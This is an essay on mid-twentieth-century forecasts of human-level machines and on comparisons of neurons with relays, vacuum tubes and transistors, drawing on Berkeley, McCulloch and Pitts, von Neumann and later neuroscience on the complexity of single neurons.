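# Early Predictions of Human-Level Machines and the Comparison of Neurons with Transistors

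## Computers, nerve cells and forecasts around 1950

In the 1950s and 1960s several founders of computing and artificial intelligence predicted when a machine would be able to do the intellectual work of an ordinary adult. Their wording varied, but most gave dates within the next few decades. In the same years neurologists and engineers were comparing the nerve cell, or neuron, with the parts of a computer, first the relay and the vacuum tube and later the transistor. A neuron either sends a pulse or stays silent, much as a computer part is either on or off. The brain was thought to have about ten billion neurons. Some forecasters based their predictions on this comparison. Others hardly relied on the brain in their reasoning, and some of the people who knew the comparison best drew pessimistic conclusions from it.

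### Relays, tubes and transistors

A digital computer of this period was essentially a large collection of switches. Each switch was either on or off, and an electrical signal could change it from one to the other. One switch can hold one binary digit, a 1 or a 0, and two switches can hold any of the four numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. Switches can also compute, because the output of one can operate the next. Two switches in a row along a wire pass current only if both are on, which is the logical operation "and". Two switches on parallel branches pass current if either is on, which is the operation "or".

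In *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, Berkeley (1949) explained to lay readers the two kinds of switch then in use. In a relay, current through a coil turns an iron core into a magnet, which pulls down a flap of iron that breaks one contact and makes another. A relay cost $5 to $10 and took at least a hundredth of a second to change. In a vacuum tube, electrons cross from one electrode to another only if the voltage on a wire grid between them allows it. A tube could change in a millionth of a second because no metal had to move, and a simple one cost between 50 cents and a dollar. Tubes were thus about ten thousand times faster than relays and cost about a tenth as much. ENIAC, the tube machine at the University of Pennsylvania, did 5,000 additions a second.

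Berkeley also designed a toy computer, Simon, which handles only the numbers 0 to 3. Its circuit for finding the negative of a number shows how switches do arithmetic. If the numbers represent quarter turns to the left, the negative of 1 is 3, because one quarter turn to the right leaves you facing the same way as three to the left. In binary, 01 becomes 11, 11 becomes 01, and 00 and 10 stay the same. The right-hand digit never changes, and the left-hand digit of the answer is 1 only when exactly one of the original digits is 1. Berkeley therefore wired the relay contacts to let current through only in those two cases, 01 and 10.

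The transistor came from Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts against a slab of germanium in December 1947 and found that the voltage on one controlled the current through the other, amplifying a signal up to a hundred times. When the device was publicly announced on 30 June 1948, the laboratories' research director, Ralph Bown, said it could do nearly everything a vacuum tube could, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*.

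Computer makers adopted the transistor slowly. The Computer History Museum's *1953* describes a prototype at Manchester University with 92 transistors, and dates the full changeover in new designs to 1960. Bell's TRADIC of January 1954 had almost 800 transistors and ran on less than 100 watts. But a transistor then cost $20, against $1 for a tube, and TRADIC was still a little slower than the tube computers of the day, according to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999). The early transistor's advantages were small size and low power. These were also the brain's most obvious advantages over a room full of tubes, so the transistor mattered to the comparison with neurons before it mattered much to computing. The first numerical comparisons, including the well-known ones by the mathematician John von Neumann, used vacuum tubes. Comparisons began to include transistors after 1948, and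 McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, mentioned them in an article for engineers as early as 1949.

### What physiologists knew about neurons

A neuron has a cell body, branching fibres called dendrites, and an axon, the fibre along which it sends pulses to other cells. Berkeley likened the neuron to the trigger of a gun. Stimulation below a certain level has no effect, while stimulation at or above that level sets off a pulse whose strength does not depend on how strong the stimulation was. Physiologists called this the all-or-none law. After each pulse, the cell needs about a millisecond to recover before it can fire again.

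A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) summarised the physiology of the time in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. No one had seen a pulse through a single synapse fire a neuron. Several neighbouring synapses had to be active within about a quarter of a millisecond, and the receiving cell then took more than half a millisecond to respond. Some synapses instead prevented the cell from firing, which is called inhibition. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a neuron fires if, over a suitable interval, the stimulating inputs outnumber the inhibiting ones by more than some threshold. He warned that this rule slightly oversimplified real neurons.

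The count of ten billion neurons appears in nearly all of this literature. Good gave it for the whole brain and assigned about half to the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, adding that the estimate for the cortex dated from 1899 and had barely changed since. Von Neumann used the same order of magnitude for the central nervous system in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The modern figure is about 86 billion, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a University of Houston radio series. The higher figure would delay a forecast based on machines repeatedly doubling in size by only about three doublings.

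A much bigger problem was that nobody knew much about what the cells were doing. Berkeley told readers that a chemical called acetylcholine seemed to carry the signal across the synapse, but that the process was poorly understood. Nobody knew, he said, how the connections between nerves allow a person to add 2 and 3. He wrote that what people knew about how the brain thinks would fit in a few pages, and what they did not know would fill many libraries. So around 1950 a forecaster had a fairly firm idea of how a single neuron responds and a usable count of neurons, but knew almost nothing about how they were connected.

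### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published a model for reasoning about how neurons are wired together. It makes five assumptions. A neuron fires fully or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active together. The only delay that matters is at the synapse, so time advances in equal steps. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing, and the connections between neurons never change.

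Take a model neuron C with two stimulating inputs, A and B. Write 1 for a pulse and 0 for silence, and call the threshold θ. Then C fires at time t if A(t − 1) + B(t − 1) ≥ θ. There are only four cases:

| A | B | Sum | C with threshold 2 | C with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires |

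Neuron C computes "A and B" with a threshold of 2 and "A or B" with a threshold of 1. The diagrams in the original paper instead keep every threshold at 2 and produce "or" by giving each input two connections to C. If B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, C computes "A and not B".

Suppose one neuron fires for "A and not B", a second fires for "B and not A", and both send their signals to a third with a threshold of 1. The third neuron fires if and only if exactly one of the original inputs fired two time steps earlier. This is the rule for the left-hand digit in Berkeley's relay circuit. Relays and idealised nerve cells can do the same piece of arithmetic, so it is easy to see why people who had worked through an example or two found the likeness compelling.

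McCulloch and Pitts wanted to explain mental events, and their example was an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly can feel hot, while one held there longer feels cold. They drew a net in which the neuron for the feeling of heat fires either when the heat receptor has fired or when the cold receptor has fired once and then stopped. The neuron for the feeling of cold fires only when the cold receptor has fired twice in a row. This net reproduces the illusion, but other nets would too, and McCulloch and Pitts recognised that different assumptions about the receptors would require different wiring.

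*The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini 2004), a close historical reading of McCulloch and Pitts's paper, describes what their model leaves out. In a living neuron, the threshold changes after each pulse, and learning alters the connections. The model's most important simplification was the assumption that all the cells keep to the same time steps, which allowed logic to replace the continuous mathematics that biophysicists had been using. McCulloch and Pitts knew about these simplifications. They argued that a net that learns can be replaced in theory by a larger fixed net with the same behaviour, but said they did not regard this replacement as an explanation of how learning happens.

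Piccinini also notes that the paper stated, without proof, that nets supplied with a tape could compute whatever a Turing machine can, and that nets without one could compute less. (A Turing machine is the abstract computer with an unlimited tape that Alan Turing described in 1936.) Mathematics had therefore not shown the brain to be a universal computer, although many people believe the paper proved that such nets could match a Turing machine, and McCulloch himself later helped to spread this belief.

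Computer circuits and nerve nets looked alike on paper partly because the same notation had described both, which is another reason for caution about the likeness. In 1945 von Neumann borrowed the McCulloch-Pitts technique to describe the design of a digital computer, and it survives in the logic diagrams that engineers draw today. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of on-off elements can carry out logic, but not how many elements a mind requires or how they must be arranged.

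### Two routes to a thinking machine

In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed the following June, Good separated two approaches to building an intelligent machine. One was to imitate the brain's physiology, at least to some extent. The other was to analyse activities that people call intelligent and reproduce them on any suitable machine, in practice by writing a program for a general-purpose computer. Good said that most of the work so far had taken the second approach, such as programs that played checkers and chess or proved theorems in logic and geometry.

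Good used the example of a baby looking at squares and circles. A programmer can define both shapes exactly on a grid of light-sensitive points and write instructions for telling them apart. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would learn to separate them without such instructions, and without its designers having to understand the classes beforehand. He called it the perceptron and built it from simplified neurons. This approach was attractive because it might produce intelligence without anyone first knowing what intelligence is. Good pointed out that this may be less hopeless than it looks, since one might copy the structure of a brain without understanding it.

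Copying the brain's structure only helps if one knows which parts to copy. Good listed fifteen features of the brain whose importance for a machine was unsettled. They included the all-or-none pulse, the number of connections, the large amount of parallel activity, the apparent randomness of the local wiring, the capacity for pain and pleasure, and the many millions of years of evolution behind the cortex. A comparison between neurons and tubes covers a small part of that list.

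Arguments that took the programming route could leave out the neuron, and Berkeley's book is a good early example despite its title. Because nobody could observe a living brain thinking in any detail, Berkeley defined thinking by behaviour, such as adding two numbers, reading a signpost and choosing a road, or looking up an address. Machines could do the equivalent of all of these, so Berkeley concluded that they could think. They could not yet make bright guesses or interpret a complex scene, as a fox can. Berkeley expected them to gain most or all of these abilities but gave no date. This confidence rested mainly on how new the machines were, since none had been finished before 1940. The reasoning did not depend on neurons working like relays.

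Both routes later produced dated forecasts. Good gave years for the first, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the earliest reasoning programs, made ten-year predictions based on the second. Ten billion neurons is a target for size. To turn it into a date, a forecaster also needed a rate of progress and a judgement about what was still missing, whether that was larger machines, better programs or knowledge of the brain. Evaluating each forecast means asking where its rate and judgement came from, and how much of its reasoning would fail if a neuron did not do the job of a switch.

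People disputed the comparison between brains and computers from the start. In January 1950, Time's *The Thinking Machine* presented to a mass readership McCulloch's view that the brain is actually a computer, with neurons serving as relays. The same article reported that some practical computer engineers deplored his analogies.

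## Treating the nerve cell as an electrical switch

Von Neumann gave the comparison between neurons and computer parts its most exact form in his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He classed the neuron, the vacuum tube and the relay together as switching organs. A switching organ responds to a certain stimulus, or combination of stimuli, with an output whose energy comes from a separate source and is only controlled by the stimulus. The output must also be strong enough to stimulate several more organs of the same kind.

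| | Relay | Vacuum tube | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two states | contact open or closed | current blocked or flowing | silent or sending a pulse |
| What controls the state | current in the coil | voltage on the grid | pulses arriving at the synapses |
| Source of the output's energy | the current supply to the switched circuit | the power supply that keeps up the voltage across the tube | the cell's metabolism |

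The separate energy source matters because a signal without one would weaken at every step, and long chains of switches would not work. A related advantage, McCulloch told engineers in 1949, is that on-off parts need a precision of only about ten per cent, because each relay sharpens the signal again. More decimal places require only more relays. In a device that represents numbers by a continuous quantity, such as a slide rule, more precise results require more precise workmanship, and even a beam balance can scarcely reach the sixth decimal place.

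### What a network of switches can compute

A model neuron with two inputs computes "and" or "or", depending on its threshold, and inhibition provides a form of "not". These three operations are enough to build any logical function, which gives an output of 1 or 0 for each combination of inputs. A network can compute such a function with one neuron for each combination that should give 1. Each of these neurons fires only for its own combination, and all of them connect to a last neuron that fires if any of them does. The same method works with relays, tubes or transistors, so a machine with enough switches could copy any network of on-off neurons.

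McCulloch pointed out a small gap in the recipe. If every cell stays silent until something stimulates it, no cell can signal that neither A nor B has fired. Sending that signal requires a cell that is active by default. The common scallop's eyes have cells like this that keep firing until light falls on them. McCulloch thought people have none, but that the constant background activity of the human nervous system has the same effect.

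The recipe can also require an impractical number of parts. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, and a hundred inputs have more than 10³⁰. Clever wiring often needs far fewer parts than this, but the proof that a network exists doesn't show how many. Von Neumann made much the same complaint about formal logic in 1948, that logicians care whether a result can be reached in a finite number of steps, but hardly ever how many. The number matters for a real machine because the machine has to finish in time and every step carries a small risk of failure.

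The switch analogy supports two different conclusions. The first is that a machine could in principle do whatever a network of on-off neurons does. This would still hold if neurons turned out to be more complicated than switches, as long as some larger group of switches could imitate each neuron. The second is that ten billion neurons are equivalent to about ten billion switches, which requires that a neuron do no more than one switch does. A forecaster needs this second conclusion to use the neuron count as a target.

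### McCulloch's ten billion relays

McCulloch stated the second conclusion about as directly as anyone. In "The Brain as a Computing Machine", an address to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in New York at the beginning of 1949, he said that the brain "is a logical machine" and that each of its roughly ten billion relays has only two states, pulse or no pulse.

He described the relay in terms his audience used every day. At rest, the outside of the cell is positive compared with the inside, by less than a tenth of a volt. If something makes a patch of the outside negative, current flows into the patch from the neighbouring surface, which then turns negative too and draws current from further along. The pulse travels down the fibre like a smoke ring. The membrane is a leaky capacitor, and each cell has its own battery, which it charges with sugar and oxygen.

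The transistor had then been public for less than a year. McCulloch called the arrangement of its electrodes the "most exciting parallel" of the moment. He did not explain the parallel, but the preceding sentences suggest what he meant. He had been saying that engineers could not compete with nature until they could print the parts of a tube with films one molecule thick between them. Even then, they would have to devise tubes with many grids, because a large nerve cell fires in response to a special combination of signals from up to a thousand nerve endings on its surface. The first transistor, with its two contacts side by side, was at least a step in that direction. The thousand endings also fit badly with his simple two-state relay, because the rule that decides between the two output states could be very complicated.

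McCulloch used the analogy to propose actual circuits, including one meant to explain how people recognise a chord whether it is played high or low. The hearing area of the cortex is laid out by pitch, with each octave taking up about the same distance. McCulloch imagined stacked layers of relays, with the incoming fibres slanting up through them. Each relay is an "and" switch that fires only if it receives a signal from its fibre and a signal sent to its whole layer at the same moment. As the second signal sweeps up through the layers, about ten times a second, the pattern of the chord shifts step by step along the scale of pitch while the intervals stay the same. The circuit would work, and it matched the fact that people can detect about ten chords a second, but this is weak evidence that the brain contains it, since many other circuits would do the same.

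McCulloch accepted this. He said that even someone who knew the brain's anatomy and physiology in detail would very rarely guess correctly how it represents a given idea. He added that genes do not hold enough information to specify all the connections between neurons. Elsewhere he told the engineers that he and Pitts had proved that a nervous system could compute any computable number, even without closed loops, but their 1943 paper did not prove this.

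### Von Neumann's reservations

Von Neumann used the same analogy but was much more cautious about it. In the 1948 lecture he treated neurons as "black boxes", parts with known responses and unexamined insides, to concentrate on how they combine. He warned that this method is a poor way of finding out whether the assumed responses are correct. That was a job for physiologists, some of whom had been insisting that the neuron is not really digital. A stimulus too weak to fire the cell still has a continuous effect, which is proportional to the stimulus at first and follows more complicated laws at higher levels. Many processes in the body are also partly chemical, and some are partly mechanical. In the control of blood pressure, a nerve signals the pressure in pulses, but the muscles that respond act on the blood by ordinary hydraulics.

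He replied to the point about weak stimuli that relays and vacuum tubes also respond continuously if you adjust the input carefully enough, yet everyone still calls them on-off devices. Probably no part is on-off under all conditions. A part counts as on-off if it works that way under the conditions in which the larger system normally uses it. He admitted that this definition depends on a judgement about what a part is for, and adopted the on-off neuron only as a working hypothesis.

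Von Neumann had more doubts by the time he wrote his last work on the subject, *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). In it he called the nervous system "prima facie digital", meaning digital at first sight. He qualified the claim because his first description of the neuron contained simplifications, and the neuron's digital character is less clear once one allows for them. The book consists of lectures that he prepared for Yale in 1956 but never finished because he was dying of cancer.

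Von Neumann's first reservation was that "and" and "or" describe a cell with two synapses well, but a single nerve cell may have hundreds. He stressed that nobody had established that such a cell follows a simple threshold rule. Which synapses receive the pulses might matter as well as how many do. A cell might fire only if the active synapses cover a particular region of its body or dendrites, or have some more complicated geometrical relation to each other.

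Timing raised further problems. Two pulses never arrive at exactly the same instant, so they must count as simultaneous if they arrive within some period, which may have no sharp end. A pulse that comes slightly too early may still have part of its effect. The cell also needs time to recover after a pulse, which von Neumann put at about 15 milliseconds for full recovery. After about 5 milliseconds it can fire again, but only if the stimulus is considerably stronger than usual, so its threshold depends on how recently it fired. Some fibres of the optic nerve respond to changes in light rather than to its level, although he thought a group of cells might be responsible for this.

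Von Neumann thought these complications might "play no useful functional role at all", or might make the brain partly analog. He also saw that they could change the count of the brain's parts. If a cell responds to some combinations of synapses and not to others, the unit to count is probably the synapse rather than the cell, which raises the total by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. A forecast based on machines repeatedly doubling in size would then need three to seven more doublings.

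How far von Neumann still believed in the analogy is open to interpretation. Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, argues that von Neumann resisted a comparison he had helped to create, and points out that most of von Neumann's book is about differences. That is a fair description of the book, but Peters goes too far when he takes "prima facie" to mean something that seems true until it is proved wrong. After listing the complications, von Neumann still wrote that the nervous system is probably mainly digital. He more firmly rejected the idea that the brain handles numbers as a computer does. He calculated that the brain would then need a precision of about 12 decimal places, which he considered quite implausible, and he concluded that its notation is statistical.

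### Objections from physiologists and engineers

The idea of the on-off neuron came from physiologists, not engineers. In *Neural Integration at the Mesoscopic Level*, a retrospective based on a 1993 lecture, the neuroscientist Theodore Bullock recalled learning as a graduate student in 1936 that the all-or-none pulse was the only known electrical activity of a neuron. Bullock chose the McCulloch-Pitts paper to represent this period, when people thought the whole cell acted as one unit.

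Contrary evidence was already available when that paper came out. Bernard Katz in 1937 and Alan Hodgkin in 1938 had found graded local activity in axons, which occurs without a full pulse. Some of their colleagues refused for years to believe it. Carl Pantin had shown in sea anemones in 1935 that one pulse can leave a junction more responsive to the next, and that the effect depends on the interval between them. In the 1950s researchers became able to record from inside cells, and the graded voltages at synapses convinced people almost at once. These were recorded at the junction of nerve and muscle in 1951 and in the central nervous system of mammals in 1955. Bullock warned that history told by a participant is among the least reliable kinds, and this is partly an account of his own side winning. But the dates show that the switch model was losing support in physiology while forecasters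 were using it.

Engineers discussed the issue in March 1955 at a convention of the Institute of Radio Engineers in New York. *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (History of Information, 2014) gives the programme. The panel was McCulloch, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Otto Schmitt of the University of Minnesota. Their questioners included Pitts, Marvin Minsky and John Mauchly, one of the designers of ENIAC. Schmitt called his contribution "The Brain as a Different Computer", and the discussion included sessions on chemical action and on "Analog vs. Digital". In 1940 Schmitt and Katz had studied electrical interaction between neighbouring nerve fibres, which a wiring diagram of separate switches leaves out.

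McCulloch, who opened the session, said nobody needed to ask whether machines could in theory do what brains do with information, because nature had supplied a working model. But he said it would be "a long time before we can match" the brain, a three-pound, 25-watt computer with ten billion relays that last a lifetime. He was the leading advocate of comparing neurons to relays, but he offered no date and evidently did not think the analogy made a human-level machine imminent.

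E. R. Lewis of the Librascope Group of General Precision made the most specific objection at a symposium at the California Institute of Technology in November 1963. His paper appears in *Self-Organizing Systems, 1963*, edited by Garvey (1963). Lewis reported that many physiologists had come to see the single nerve cell as a potentially complex information processor, "far removed from the simple two-state device" of the early models. He cited a 1959 article in *Science* in which Bullock had summed up the new view.

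Lewis described the kinds of electrical activity below the level of a full pulse. A synapse turns incoming pulses into a lasting voltage, whose delay, height and rate of fading vary from one synapse to another. A run of pulses can make the synapse progressively more responsive, or less. Some cells have their own slow rhythm, from ten or more cycles a second to one every ten seconds, which works like a clock. Other regions of the cell amplify small voltages by an amount that depends on how fast the voltage rises. If it rises slowly enough, it can go well past the usual threshold without setting off a pulse.

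Lewis then built an electronic neuron based on equations that Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had published in 1952. The equations describe how the flow of sodium and potassium ions produces a pulse in the giant axon of the squid. Lewis's circuits used filters to compute how easily each ion passes through the membrane and multipliers to turn the result into a current. After slight adjustments, the device reproduced both the full pulse and all the smaller kinds of activity. This is good evidence that electronics can imitate neurons, but it is also evidence against the claim that one neuron equals one switch, since imitating a single cell took an assembly of components.

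### Measuring what one neuron can do

One way to test the switch model is to look for a single cell that does something no threshold unit can do. The standard example is "exclusive or", which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose inputs A and B add amounts a and b, and the unit fires when the sum reaches a threshold θ. It must stay silent with no input, so θ is greater than 0. It must fire for A alone and for B alone, so a and b are each at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are active. A network of McCulloch-Pitts neurons therefore needs several cells to compute exclusive or.

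A single living neuron can apparently compute an "exclusive or". *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings and models of human cells from tissue that surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. In these cells, the main dendrite produces a local pulse when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. Other branches of the same cell act as "and" switches, and the cell body acts as an "or". According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, pulses of this kind reach their full height when the stimulus is just at the threshold, and stronger stimuli dampen them. The review also describes a 2003 study in which Poirazi and Mel needed a two-layer artificial network to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex.

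Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) gave a larger estimate of this complexity in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They started from an existing computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex, which includes the full shape of its dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel. They fed random pulses to its synapses and recorded when it fired, to the nearest millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict the firing from the inputs, to find how large a network had to be.

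As a check, they first tried the method on a textbook model neuron, which adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit copied it almost perfectly. For the detailed cell, they searched thoroughly among ordinary fully connected networks and found none that worked well. They got a good match only with a network that also analyses patterns over time, with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. It scored 0.991 for separating milliseconds with a pulse from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

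Most of the complexity came from one type of molecule, the NMDA receptor. The current through it depends on the local voltage, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Von Neumann had worried about these two things, the position of the active synapses and the summation of pulses over time. The review *Local processors* reports that the effect of position also occurs in living animals. Inputs that are far apart in space and time mostly just add up, while inputs that arrive within milliseconds and thousandths of a millimetre of each other can set off a pulse in the dendrite. After learning, synapses that are active in the same task tend to lie close together on a branch.

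Human neurons may be more complex still. According to Shapira and colleagues, Aizenbud and colleagues used the same method and found that networks of every depth they tried copied a human cell less well than a rat cell. The human cell could also sustain about 25 independent NMDA pulses in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in the rat cell.

The seven-layer figure does not show that one neuron is worth seven layers of computer hardware. Beniaguev and colleagues call it an upper bound because their training might have missed a smaller network. Their network also had to copy a simulated neuron driven by random inputs, with millisecond accuracy that the brain may not use. Von Neumann's reply applies here as well, since a network trained to reproduce every voltage inside a vacuum tube would probably also need more than one unit, even though the tube is a switch. A more recent result suggests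 that a copy could need less computation. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) closely matched the voltage of a detailed simulated neuron using a model of the cell body alone, with a learned term standing in for the currents from the dendrites. The match depended on that term, so the dendrites did affect the voltage.

### Whether the detail matters

Recordings from living brains give a simpler picture. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, asked how well one can predict whether a neuron fires from a weighted sum of the activity of other neurons, with no allowance for special combinations. The model is

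P(y = 1) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

Here y is 1 if the neuron fires, each x is 1 if the corresponding input neuron is active, the weights w and the constant b are estimated from the data, and σ is a smooth curve that converts the sum into a probability. The model is essentially a McCulloch-Pitts neuron with adjustable weights and a soft threshold. It would fail completely for a cell that computed "exclusive or", so the test could have come out negative.

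Among 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, 15 inputs accounted for half of the uncertainty about the typical neuron's firing, and 214 accounted for over 90%. In the visual cortex, 108 inputs accounted for 91%. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose entire brain can be recorded, five inputs accounted for 62%. Lynn concluded that simple artificial models describe most neurons.

These findings do not really contradict the work on dendrites. Lynn chose as inputs the cells that best predicted the neuron's activity, which may not be the cells that connect to it. Two neurons that receive the same signals will predict each other well however each combines its inputs, and Lynn acknowledges that such shared signals could explain the weights. The hippocampal data also came in steps of 30 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond in the simulations. So a neuron could be capable of complex computation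 and still behave much like a simple unit in ordinary use and at coarser timescales.

A more general reply is that a model can leave out any detail that does not affect the behaviour of the whole system. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish details that serve a computation from details that constrain it. A computer needs chemically treated silicon, but the treatment does not affect which programs can run, whereas the size of the memory does. They suspect that dendrites, ion channels and the exact timing of pulses mostly serve the brain's computations rather than constrain them. Their best evidence is that simple artificial networks trained on a task sometimes arrive at the same solution as the brain. For example, networks trained to keep track of their position developed the same kind of circuit that biologists have found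 in the fly. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that their thesis is far from established, especially for vision, where nobody knows what procedure the brain follows.

The success of artificial intelligence is further evidence on this side. The standard artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. *A Programmer's Guide to Cascaded Adaptive Combiners* (2026) calls this an extreme simplification of the biological cell, but highly effective in practice. Today's language models consist largely of such sums, with a few other simple operations, and have nothing like a dendrite. Intelligent behaviour therefore does not seem to require complicated neurons. However, the brain may use one complicated neuron to do what an artificial network does with many simple ones.

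The artificial neuron is also much more than a switch. Its weights, and usually its output, are graded numbers, and it has to multiply each input by a weight. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* estimates how many elementary on-off operations a multiplication takes. Two numbers of ten decimal places have about 30 binary digits each, so multiplying them takes roughly 30 × 30, or about a thousand, operations. Modern networks often use much shorter numbers, but even with eight binary digits the same count gives 64 operations for each connection. According to Lynn, mammalian neurons receive thousands to tens of thousands of inputs. With a thousand inputs and eight-digit numbers, one update of a very simple artificial neuron takes 64,000 switch operations, not counting the additions.

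## Comparing neurons with tubes and transistors by speed, size and power

If a neuron does the same job as a switch, the two can be compared on how well they do it. Von Neumann did this in a few pages of *The Computer & the Brain*, using vacuum tubes and transistors as the switches. The tubes and transistors were far faster, but neurons were so small and used so little power that they had the advantage overall. Most people who made such comparisons took them as a sign of how far engineering still had to go.

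### Von Neumann's calculation

A pulse that arrives at a synapse can set off the next cell within a few ten-thousandths of a second. Von Neumann thought this figure made the neuron seem too fast, so he included its 15 milliseconds of recovery and put its reaction time at about 10⁻² seconds. Tubes and transistors in large machines took between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ seconds, including recovery.

To estimate a neuron's size, he divided the brain's volume of about a litre by ten billion neurons, which gives 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres each. For the machine, he used how densely engineers could pack the parts, which he thought fairer than the volume of a bare component. A few thousand transistors fitted into one or a few cubic feet, which is 10 to 100 cubic centimetres each. Tubes needed about ten times as much room.

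For power, he divided the brain's consumption of about 10 watts by the same ten billion neurons and got about a billionth of a watt per neuron. A transistor could run on as little as a tenth of a watt, which agrees with the power consumption of Bell's TRADIC.

| | Neuron | Vacuum tube | Transistor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | about 10⁻² s | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ s | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ s | machine, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
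| Volume per part | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | a few hundred cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | brain, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ W | 5 to 10 W | 10⁻¹ W | brain, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

Von Neumann divided the brain's advantage in size and power by the machine's advantage in speed and got about 10⁴. A given volume of brain therefore performs about ten thousand times as many switching actions per second as the same volume of electronics, and the ratio is about the same per watt.

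This result is rough. The extremes of his ranges give values from 10³ to 10⁵. His power factor fits only the transistor, since a tube uses nearly 10¹⁰ times as much power as a neuron. If he had counted only the time a signal takes to cross a synapse, his estimate of the neuron's speed would have been fifty to a hundred times higher, and his estimate of the brain's advantage would have been near a million.

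Von Neumann checked his figure for volume by comparing the working gap inside each part. In a neuron this is the thickness of the cell membrane, which he put at a few tenths of a micron (thousandth of a millimetre). In a tube it is the distance from the grid to the electrode that emits electrons, up to about a millimetre. The ratio is about a thousand, and its cube is a billion, which agrees with his figure. The printed text gives the ratio as 10³ on one page and 10² on the next. A thousand is about right for the tube and a few hundred for the transistor, and the final result depends on neither. He was already ill when he wrote most of the manuscript, according to his widow Klara's preface in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, which may explain why the slip survived. The agreement between the two methods was also partly luck. Cell membranes are only about a hundredth of a micron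 thick, which makes the ratio of lengths roughly ten thousand or more, and its cube a trillion or more.

The same calculation had come out a hundred times worse for the machine in 1948. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann estimated that a tube had a billion times the volume and power consumption of a neuron but only somewhat over a thousand times its speed, making it about a million times less efficient. Some of the later improvement came from better hardware, because transistors saved space and power and circuits had become faster. The rest came from changes in his assumptions. In 1948 he had allowed the neuron 5 milliseconds to recover instead of 15, and had reduced the tube's speed advantage from 5,000 to 2,000 because tubes in a computer rarely work at their full rate all the time. These two assumptions alone account for a factor of seven or eight.

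### Why speed cannot simply replace numbers

Von Neumann warned against relying on the single figure of 10⁴ soon after deriving it. Relying on it means assuming that one fast part can replace many slow ones, or the reverse, in any task. But some tasks are serial, where each step needs the result of the one before, and others are parallel, where many steps can happen at once.

The "logical depth" of a problem is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The information theorist Shannon (1958) wrote in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that it could reach ten million or more in a computer calculation. A chain of ten million neurons, at half a millisecond per synapse, would take 5,000 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half. The brain's billions of other neurons could not shorten this time. A machine that takes a microsecond per step would finish in ten seconds.

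If ten billion neurons each act once at the same time, they need about 15 milliseconds, including recovery. A machine with ten thousand switches, each acting once a microsecond, would need a million rounds, or one second, to perform the same number of actions. It would also have to store the results of each round until later rounds needed them. ENIAC, with about 20,000 tubes, could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, equivalent to about 700 binary digits. Computer engineers made a similar complaint to Time, saying that their tubes were already a thousand times faster than neurons but that the machines needed better memory.

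Neither neurons nor tubes and transistors are better overall. Von Neumann concluded that an efficient brain will tend to do many things at once, while an efficient machine will tend to do them one after another and need more memory. He also expected their logical organisation to differ widely, so a machine with as many switches as the brain has neurons might still need a different logical design.

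Later readers have disagreed about how the brain makes up for its slow parts. In their introduction to a later edition of von Neumann's book, the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland described the brain as a massively parallel analog machine. Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* objects that von Neumann never attributed much of the brain's performance to its analog side. Judging by these pages, the objection is right, because his argument about speed needs only a large number of neurons working together.

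### The power of Niagara Falls

McCulloch described the same gap to electrical engineers in 1949. He said that a tube computer with as many relays as a human head would not fit in a large building, and that it would take Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. He added that ENIAC had no more relays than a flatworm.

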